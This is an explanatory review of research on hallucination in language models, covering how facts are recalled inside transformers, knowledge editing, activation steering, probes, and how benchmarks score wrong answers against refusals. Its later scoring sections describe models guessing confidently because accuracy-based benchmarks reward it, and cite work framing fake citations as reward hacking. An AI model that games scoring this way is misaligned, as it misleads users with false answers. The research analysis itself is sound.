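# Reducing hallucination in language models by editing weights or steering activations: methods and evidence

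## How a language model recalls a fact, and what can be changed inside it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes which words are likely to come next, given the words so far, adds one of them, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They can give fluent answers that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion adjustable numbers, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all of them wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

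A web search or a document containing the date would correct the model's answer from outside. A separate line of research works inside the model, altering either the stored numbers it uses to compute answers (its weights) or the intermediate results of that computation (its activations). For the birthday question, it would be useful to make the model either give the right date or decline to answer. Whoever makes the change needs to know the date only in the first case.

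### False, unfaithful and outdated answers

The kind of hallucination that matters most for these methods is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported, typically a false answer to a factual question asked without a document to consult. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. The paper proposes that an output is a hallucination if it makes at least one claim that is false according to a chosen reference. Under this definition, whoever runs the test must say what the reference is and which source wins when two conflict. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference is the passage, but correct if the reference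 is the real world.

The same ambiguity appears in questions about the latest Summer Olympics, which *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example to sort errors. A model that answers "Cape Town" gives a false answer, since the Games have never taken place there. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may answer "Tokyo", which is outdated. If a model is given a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is unfaithful to the document, even though it is true of the world.

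Bang and colleagues do not count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does count such cases. Its running example is a model that names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist after Jakub Pachocki had taken over the post. For repairing a model, what has gone wrong matters more than the label. In the Tokyo and Sutskever examples, the model correctly recalls a stored fact that needs replacing, while in the birthday example there may be no stored fact to replace. An unfaithful answer points to a fault in how the model uses the document, which editing the model's stored facts would not obviously fix.

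### Weights, activations and the parts of a layer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta). The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one question to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text. In an example from *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026), the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball is in the weights even while the model is processing something unrelated, but it appears in the activations only when the text triggers it.

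Each token position has its own running vector, and the name for this vector as it travels up through the layers is the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite it. The layer computes two contributions and adds them:

*x*′ = *x* + *a* + *m*

Here *x* is the vector before the layer and *x*′ the vector after it, *a* comes from the layer's attention heads, and *m* comes from its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which the components communicate. Intervention is practical because the components share this one channel and their outputs are added together in it. A researcher can remove one component's contribution and see how the answer changes, or add a vector that no component produced.

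Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one for relevance, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to write a weighted mixture of information from those positions into the current one. Each layer has many heads, and different heads pick out different information.

The MLP works on one position at a time. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and the extra gate that many recent models have, it computes

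*m* = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁(*x* + *a*))

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights. The first table compares the incoming vector with thousands of stored patterns. The function σ suppresses the weak matches. For each strong match, the second table then adds a stored vector to the stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for locating and changing such components, define a neuron as one pattern together with the vector it triggers. The arrangement resembles a lookup table, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of a model's weights according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), so they were a natural place to go looking for facts.

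A property such as "this is about basketball" usually corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors, which researchers call a feature. Beckmann compares features to sliders, and each component of the model moves some of them up or down. Models represent far more features than they have neurons, so a feature is generally spread over many neurons, and a single neuron takes part in several features.

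### From the name to the answer

Beckmann uses the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays" as an idealised example. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone is enough to identify the player. In the early layers, an attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so that the vector there represents the whole name. In the MLP layers at that position, the first table matches "Michael Jordan", and the second adds what the weights associate with the name, such as playing basketball and the Chicago Bulls. In later layers, attention heads at the final position, "plays", copy the attribute that fits the sentence from the vector at "Jordan", and the model outputs "basketball".

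Much of the evidence on how language models recall facts comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The researchers disabled parts of the computation in two older models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J with 6 billion, using about 1,200 fill-in-the-blank sentences for each. When they stopped the final position from drawing on the subject's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by as much as 60%. They also converted the vector at the last word of the name into a list of the vocabulary words that scored highest. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words on these lists also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off a run of ten early MLP layers in GPT-2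 cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

The evidence for the last step is weaker. The test found a hand-over in only 68% of the GPT-2 sentences, meaning that at least one layer's attention output at the final position ranked the eventual answer above every other word. In 30% of the hand-overs in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, at least one attention head stored the pairing of subject and answer in its own weights, so some factual associations are in attention heads as well as in MLP layers.

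*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds a more complicated hand-over, in which some heads respond mainly to the subject and others mainly to the relation, meaning the kind of fact needed to complete the sentence. The model adds up their contributions to produce the answer. The relation heads raise the scores of suitable answers in general, without favouring the correct one for the subject. This may explain the birthday error, though nobody has tested it on DeepSeek-V3. The word "birthday" might raise the scores of dates in general, so that a date scores highest even when the name adds nothing specific.

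### How far the account holds

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this account the "canonical picture". It is a good first approximation, but the details vary with the model and the method used to study it. Earlier work pointed to the middle MLP layers as the place where facts are stored, while Geva and colleagues put more weight on the early ones. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models and found the expected pattern in the GPT and Llama families. In models based on Qwen, a family from Alibaba, early attention mattered more than the MLP layers. One of their tests did not show this difference, which appeared only under a blunter intervention that blocked the components' output altogether.

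In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) call the idea that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". For sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only a few chosen layers process Merkel's name, fed the remaining layers activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still answered "German". Across 2,000 sentences per model, the smallest sufficient set averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial word vectors as one layer. The layers in a set were often not consecutive. For about four facts in five, a second, deeper set of layers was also sufficient. It is unknown whether models use these alternative sets in ordinary operation. If they do, a model corrected at one layer could still retrieve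 the old answer through others.

All of these experiments use small open models and short sentences with one-word answers, and nearly all keep only the sentences that the model completes correctly, so they describe recall when it works. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2 models and notes that research on recall has mostly left hallucination aside. It cites earlier work that traces false answers to early MLP layers that add too little about the subject and to later layers that fail to pick out the right attribute. These two faults roughly match a distinction that *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) draws from behaviour alone, between facts a model has not encoded and facts it has encoded but cannot reliably recall.

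### Three kinds of intervention

The most direct repair is knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to give it a new answer about a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. Huang and colleagues describe an edit with four items: the subject (OpenAI), the relation (chief scientist), the old answer (Sutskever) and the new one (Pachocki). Locate-then-edit methods first search for the layers that hold the fact, then rewrite weights there. The search often uses causal tracing, which disturbs the computation and looks for the activations that restore the answer. The editor needs access to the weights and must know the true answer, so someone who doesn't know Kalai's date can't use this method to correct it.

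An operator can change a model's activations while it runs without changing its weights. In the most common method, steering, the operator picks a direction *d* and a strength α and replaces the residual stream vector *x* with *x* + α*d*. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how researchers held a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Steering for truthfulness uses a different direction and a lower strength. The operator needs access to the activations during the run, which for most outsiders means a model with open weights, and usually a set of labelled examples from which to estimate *d*. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of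 116 works, treats access to weights and labelled examples as separate requirements, because a method can need one without the other. Steering does not require the true answer to the question. However, a general "truthful" direction does not contain specific facts such as birthdays, so it can at best bring out a date the model has already stored or make the model more likely to decline to answer, as Ferrando and colleagues did with features that track whether the model recognises a name.

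The remaining option is to train the model on signals from its own activations. Researchers first build a detector, often a small classifier called a probe, that estimates from the activations whether an answer is wrong. They then use its output as feedback in further training, which puts the correction in the weights. This requires access to both weights and activations, and a set of answers labelled right or wrong for building the detector. The later training can include questions whose true answers are unknown. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a weak signal of this kind, a single feature active just before the answer begins. It separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Training on a detector of that quality would reward a fair number of false answers and penalise some true ones.

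## Finding out whether a fact is missing or only hard to recall

A false answer looks the same to a user whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and failed to produce it, but the remedies differ. If DeepSeek-V3's weights store Adam Kalai's birthday, a change that adds no information might be enough for the model to produce it. Otherwise, someone has to supply the date or get the model to decline to answer.

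In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters in practice. For three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they collected two sets of wrong answers to factual questions. One set came from questions the model consistently got wrong under a direct prompt. The other came from questions it consistently got right under a direct prompt but wrong under another prompt with the same meaning. Steering removed at most 22% of the errors on facts the model had shown it could produce, and less than 8% of the errors on facts it seemed to lack. The two sets are extremes, and questions in between would probably show a less clear contrast.

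### Sorting facts into five profiles

Calderon and colleagues built a finer benchmark called WikiProfile. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked facts from Wikipedia pages, wrote questions about them, and used web search to discard any question with more than one defensible answer. After a manual check of doubtful cases, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions each.

One of the facts is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Its ten questions are:

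- two priming tasks, which give the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name comes, and ask it either to continue the sentence or to name the bassist
- two direct questions, which ask for the bassist without the surrounding text, once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday wording
- two reverse questions, which give Paterson's name and ask for the band, again in two wordings
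- multiple-choice versions of the four direct and reverse questions

Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. Thinking here means that the model writes out intermediate text before its answer, either because its developer trained it to or because the prompt asks for it. If *c* of the eight responses to a question *q* are correct and *i* are incorrect, the grade is

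*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

which leaves out the few responses too vague to mark. A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 on at least one of the two priming tasks, without thinking. It knows the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. The researchers ask for only one success in the first case because reproducing a fact in any context is evidence of storage. They ask for four in the second because knowledge of a fact should survive a change of wording or direction.

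Suppose a model completes the Love and Money sentence correctly 7 times out of 8. Its priming grade is 0.875, so it encodes the fact. It then answers the two direct questions correctly 6 and 5 times out of 8, and the two reverse questions 2 and 1 times out of 8. The direct grades of 0.75 and 0.625 pass, but the reverse grades of 0.25 and 0.125 do not, so the model does not know the fact. An ordinary benchmark would usually mark this model right if it asked only a direct question, and wrong if it asked only a reverse one.

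Running the four questions again with thinking enabled places each fact in one of five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models in the study and for a mid-sized open model.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 23.6 |
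| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 32.8 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 35.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall about 26% of all the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 about 34%. Thinking recovers 58% of these facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for GPT-5. For every model trained to think, the share recovered is between 40% and 65%. When a model does not encode a fact, thinking helps in fewer than 20% of cases. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for the strongest models.

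That conclusion does not carry over to small models. Google's open model Gemma 3 fails to encode more than a third of the facts in its version with 12 billion weights, and 85% in its smallest version, with 1 billion. The largest version, with 27 billion, fails to encode only 23%, but its recall failures rise to 32%, from 13% in the smallest. Outside researchers usually edit and steer models in this size range, where a wrong answer may well occur because the model hasn't encoded the fact.

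### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails most often for obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among the facts it encoded, it recalled only 63.3% of the obscure ones without thinking, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A lack of storage capacity, which researchers have usually blamed for errors about obscure subjects, looks like an incomplete explanation for the largest models.

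Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on the direction of the question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they tested this with invented celebrities so that the models could not draw on earlier training. After learning that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", a model typically cannot name the director when given only the title.

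*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always produce a fair question. For example, WikiProfile includes the fact that the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Other films may have premiered there too, so the reverse question has to include the director's name.

GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse.

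It is also possible that the backward link is missing. When "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can recall the band's bassist and check that he matches, which takes only the forward link. In Geva and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J, the subject's name brought up the stored attributes, so "Bobby Paterson" might bring up nothing about the band. Thinking narrows GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2, but the model could be listing candidate bands and checking each one with the forward link. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results on reversal tasks after training on text in both word orders with names kept intact. That result fits a missing backward link at least as well as a blocked one.

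### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking helps language models answer factual questions even when there is nothing to work out, such as who played bass in a band. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for this in experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with ordinary thinking. The filler therefore seems to provide much of the gain on a single attempt, but it falls further short of real reasoning over many attempts.

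The second reason is that related facts help the model recall the answer. Without thinking, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement naming the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list, with thinking off. It answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

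The facts a model recalls while working toward an answer can be false. When all of them were true, 41.4% of attempts on SimpleQA-Verified ended in a right answer, against 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of that difference arises because models make more errors on hard questions, both in the facts they recall and in their final answers. The gap was smaller, but remained, among attempts at the same question.

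Step-by-step reasoning also seems to help recall more in models trained for it. The Gemma 3 models reason this way only when prompted to, and doing so recovered at most about a fifth of the facts they encoded but did not recall directly. In the three larger versions, it also made correct answers less consistent. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason do not recall facts as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) can improve their recall.

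### Right answers that show up only in the activations

WikiProfile relies entirely on what models write. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked at activations as well. They took about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and defined the model's knowledge, relative to some way of scoring answers, as

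*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Some scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to generate the answer, or to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is right. The researchers compared these with the score from a probe trained on the model's activations. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the probe's score gives a clearly higher *K* than every output score.

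One of the questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and "BMW" is the answer Gemma 2 9B is most likely to generate. Of the six candidate answers shown for this model, two are correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four are incorrect, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking by probability places the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, while the probe does so in all eight. However, the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", is only 0.465, so it rates even that answer as slightly more likely wrong than right.

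Across all the questions, *K* was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best output score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every incorrect one.

This is better evidence of storage than a probe that only flags doubtful answers, because a model can represent "BMW" as doubtful without storing who does make the bus. But it still only shows that the model can recognise the answer in a list. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the right answer to the list, which requires already knowing it. They also tried only one wording of each question, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better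 prompt might get the model to write some of this hidden knowledge.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment, using a probe to choose among 30 answers from Mistral 7B, another open model. The probe barely improved accuracy on trivia questions that the model mostly answered correctly. Where the model usually gave a wrong answer, or split its answers between a right and a wrong one, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases. The researchers present the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a remedy, and their probes generalized poorly to tasks that needed different skills.

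Their probes were also weakest at predicting whether a model would keep repeating the same wrong answer, with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67. The probes, which used the model's activations, predicted whether it would scatter its responses over many different answers with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90.

### How generous the tests of storage are

The figure of 95 to 98% applies to facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training text. A model may lack a much larger share of the facts in local newspapers or company records, and Kalai's birthday could easily be one of them. The figure may also be too high because the priming text, typically about 100 words long, might let a model guess an answer it has not stored. However, the researchers filtered out facts that looked guessable. The strongest models also still counted as encoding nearly all the facts when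 they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, which in effect allows no incorrect responses.

More seriously, the definitions themselves create part of the gap between encoding and knowledge. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, and as known if it passes four out of four. A model that passed each question independently with probability 0.9 would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66% (0.9⁴), even with no difference between storage and recall. If the probability were 0.96 for popular facts and 0.89 for obscure ones, the model would encode nearly all of both but know 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the obscure ones, much like Gemini 3 Pro.

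The direct questions alone give a cleaner comparison, since they ask for the same name as the priming tasks. GPT-5 failed at least one of them for 17% of the facts it encoded. This is about half the headline gap, but it still means the model can supply many facts in context that it does not reliably supply on request. The arithmetic also cannot explain why thinking recovers so many more encoded facts than unencoded ones. If passes were independent, thinking would recover both at the same rate.

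Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test that is easier to run and needs no source text. They rephrase the question and vary the instructions and sampling settings, then count an error as recoverable if the right answer ever appears and persistent if it never does. With ten rephrasings, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B gave the right answer at least once for about 62% of the questions they had first got wrong. Seven existing methods based on the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only 4% of the persistent ones.

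One right answer in many attempts is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact. A model that picks at random among ten plausible answers has a 65% chance of giving the right one at least once in ten attempts. In Kim and colleagues' data, the median recoverable question was answered correctly in 13% to 17% of its rephrasings, depending on the model. Wrong answers to every rephrasing don't prove that the fact is missing either, because another prompt might produce the right answer. Calderon and colleagues compared formal and everyday wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference, so no wording seems to be generally better.

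### What the diagnosis means for editing and steering

If a fact is missing from the model, the remedy is to edit it in when someone knows the answer, and otherwise to get the model to decline. Getting it to decline may be easy. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, persistent errors fell from 36% of the initially wrong answers to 4%, and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

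An encoding failure can also mean that the model has stored something false or outdated, such as Ilya Sutskever's former post at OpenAI. WikiProfile does not distinguish this from a missing fact, since it records only that the model didn't give the right answer. Repeated sampling gives a hint. A model that names Sutskever every time has probably learned the association, whereas the three different dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for one birthday look more like guesses.

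If the model stores the fact but fails to recall it, rephrasing and thinking are the obvious first things to try because they need no access to the weights. Kim and colleagues report that most of the audited papers that concluded a model needed outside knowledge had never checked whether rephrasing would remove the error. Among interventions inside the model, steering is the natural fit, and it restored some answers in Simhi and colleagues' experiment. Editing could also help, but it would add a fact that the weights already contain. If the edit linked Love and Money to Bobby Paterson only in that direction, questions that start from Paterson could still fail.

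Calderon's, Kim's and Gekhman's tests all require knowing the right answer in advance. A developer can run them on a set of questions with verified answers to estimate how many of a model's errors come from missing facts, and choose a method accordingly. But a user who doesn't know Kalai's birthday can't use them to find out whether the model has it stored.

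## Measuring whether hallucination has fallen

A model that declines every question never gives a false answer, so a drop in false answers alone does not show that an intervention has made the model more useful. A developer has to test the model on questions with verified answers before and after the change, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

### Coverage and selective error

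Coverage, *C*, is the share of questions the model attempts to answer. Selective error, *R*, is the share of those attempts that are wrong. Multiplying the two gives the wrong answers per question asked:

*C* × *R* = (attempted / asked) × (wrong / attempted) = wrong / asked

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions and gets 60 right. Intervention A makes it decline 30 of the questions. Intervention B makes it get 70 right and decline none.

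| | Right | Wrong | Declined | *C* | *R* | *C* × *R* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Intervention A | 55 | 15 | 30 | 70% | 21% | 15% |
| Intervention B | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

A removes 25 wrong answers and B removes ten, so A is better if only wrong answers count. But A also removes five right answers, while B adds some. A research team could truthfully report either as a reduction in hallucination.

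A at least chooses which questions to decline better than chance. If the model had declined 30 questions at random, it would have kept about 42 right answers and 28 wrong ones. Wrong answers per question would have fallen from 40% to 28%, but selective error would have stayed at 40%. Huang warns that a method with a lower *C* × *R* may only be answering fewer questions, and recommends comparing methods at the same coverage where the task allows it. For A, the comparison would be with the original model after it declines the 30 questions on which its confidence is lowest, to see whether it still gets more than 15 of the other 70 wrong.

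Totals also don't show what happened to individual questions. A's figures could have come from a model that declined 25 questions it used to get wrong and five it used to get right. They could equally have come from a model that corrected ten wrong answers, then declined 15 other questions it used to get wrong and 15 it used to get right. The second model has learned or recalled something, but it has also lost three times as many right answers as the first.

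Whether A or B is preferable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, the original model scores 60 − 40*L*, A scores 55 − 15*L*, and B scores 70 − 30*L*. With no penalty, B scores highest and A scores lower than the original model. At *L* = 1, A and B tie on 40 points. At *L* = 3, A scores 10 and B scores −20, which is worse than the 0 a model would score by refusing every question. No single penalty suits every use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

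### How scoring can reward guessing

The penalty also determines when a guess is worth making. If a model has probability *p* of being right, an answer earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average, and declining earns nothing. The model should therefore answer when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly, and accuracy has no penalty. Under that rule a one-in-365 guess at Adam Kalai's birthday is better than admitting ignorance.

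This is the second half of the argument that Kalai and colleagues made in September 2025. The first half concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Even if every statement in that text were true, a model that generates only true statements would have to distinguish them from plausible false ones. They express this as an inequality:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − *v*/*e* − δ

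The misclassification rate is the share of mistakes made when the model's own probabilities are used to sort an equal mix of true statements and random falsehoods. *v* is the number of valid replies and *e* is the number of false ones. For a birthday, there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so *v*/*e* is tiny. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining tends to make small.

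Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. Researchers have shown that, in a simplified setting, the rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a pretrained model should give false dates at least about 20% of the time.

Later training could teach the model to decline to answer instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers choose models and methods by their benchmark scores. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than for an answer rated fair that contained false statements.

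The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, tests how judging by accuracy would affect a developer's choice. The researchers asked four models each of the 4,326 short factual questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark twice. Each model then compared its two answers and declined to answer if it judged that they disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% to 61% and wrong ones from about 28% to 9%. For GPT-5, right answers fell from 49% to 42% and wrong ones from about 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change, even though it removed two thirds of the wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the change improves all four models' scores.

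A model can score higher on accuracy by attempting more questions, even if it knows no more. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but when researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini attempted nearly everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's additional attempts were right, so it had withheld few right answers by declining earlier.

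Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, an "open rubric", so that a model can guess in an exam and decline when unsure elsewhere. With open rubrics, the agreement check helped all four models at every penalty they tried. At zero penalty, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining. The researchers acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. Stating one also didn't cure overconfidence. Without the agreement check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. The experiment changed only the prompts, and training models under such rules might work better.

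The theory explains why a developer might tolerate guessing, but showing that scoring caused the guessing is harder. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both inability to recall a fact and a reward for answering anyway, without separating the two empirically. It adds an experiment comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model can recall little in either case, but the honest answer is different for each kind of question.

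*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations for hallucination. One is training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. The other is a proof that no computable model can match the truth on every possible input. In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer. The two positions are compatible if the proof counts a refusal as a failure to match the truth.

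Developers also respond differently to the same benchmarks. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 left about two thirds of the questions unanswered, which greatly lowered their accuracy. Scoring may encourage guessing, but developers can evidently still release models that often decline to answer.

### Benchmarks with short answers

SimpleQA has a grading model mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are right, which simplifies to

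F1 = 2 × right / (asked + attempted)

The original model in the example above scores 60%, A scores 65% and B scores 70%. F1 gives some credit for declining to answer, but it still rewards fairly weak guesses. One more attempt raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so a model with an F1 of 60% gains by answering any question it has more than a 30% chance of getting right.

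Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and many near-duplicate questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Their replacement, SimpleQA Verified, keeps 1,000 questions and accepts numerical answers within a set range. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so small gains could be due to chance.

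Deduplication for the new set favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new set than on the original, while no other model's score fell significantly. The selection may have made the new set unusually hard for those three models and related ones.

The results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 show why F1 should be reported with its components. Both models got about 46% of their attempts wrong. GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions, answering 50.9% correctly and 43.7% incorrectly. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%, answering 19.2% correctly and 16.3% incorrectly. GPT-5's F1 score was 52.3% and Claude Opus 4's was 28.3%, almost entirely because GPT-5 attempted more questions.

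Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified has risen since then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But scores from different testers may not be comparable. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, in August 2026 Epoch began telling models not to decline to answer. When it had given models only the question, refusal rates had ranged from 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Epoch's newer scores better measure what a model can recall when told to answer, but an intervention that teaches a model to decline could show no benefit on them. Epoch also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the questions.

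Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give models the opposite instruction, to answer only if confident. Their 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / asked

which amounts to a penalty of 1. At launch only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined everything would have come fourth.

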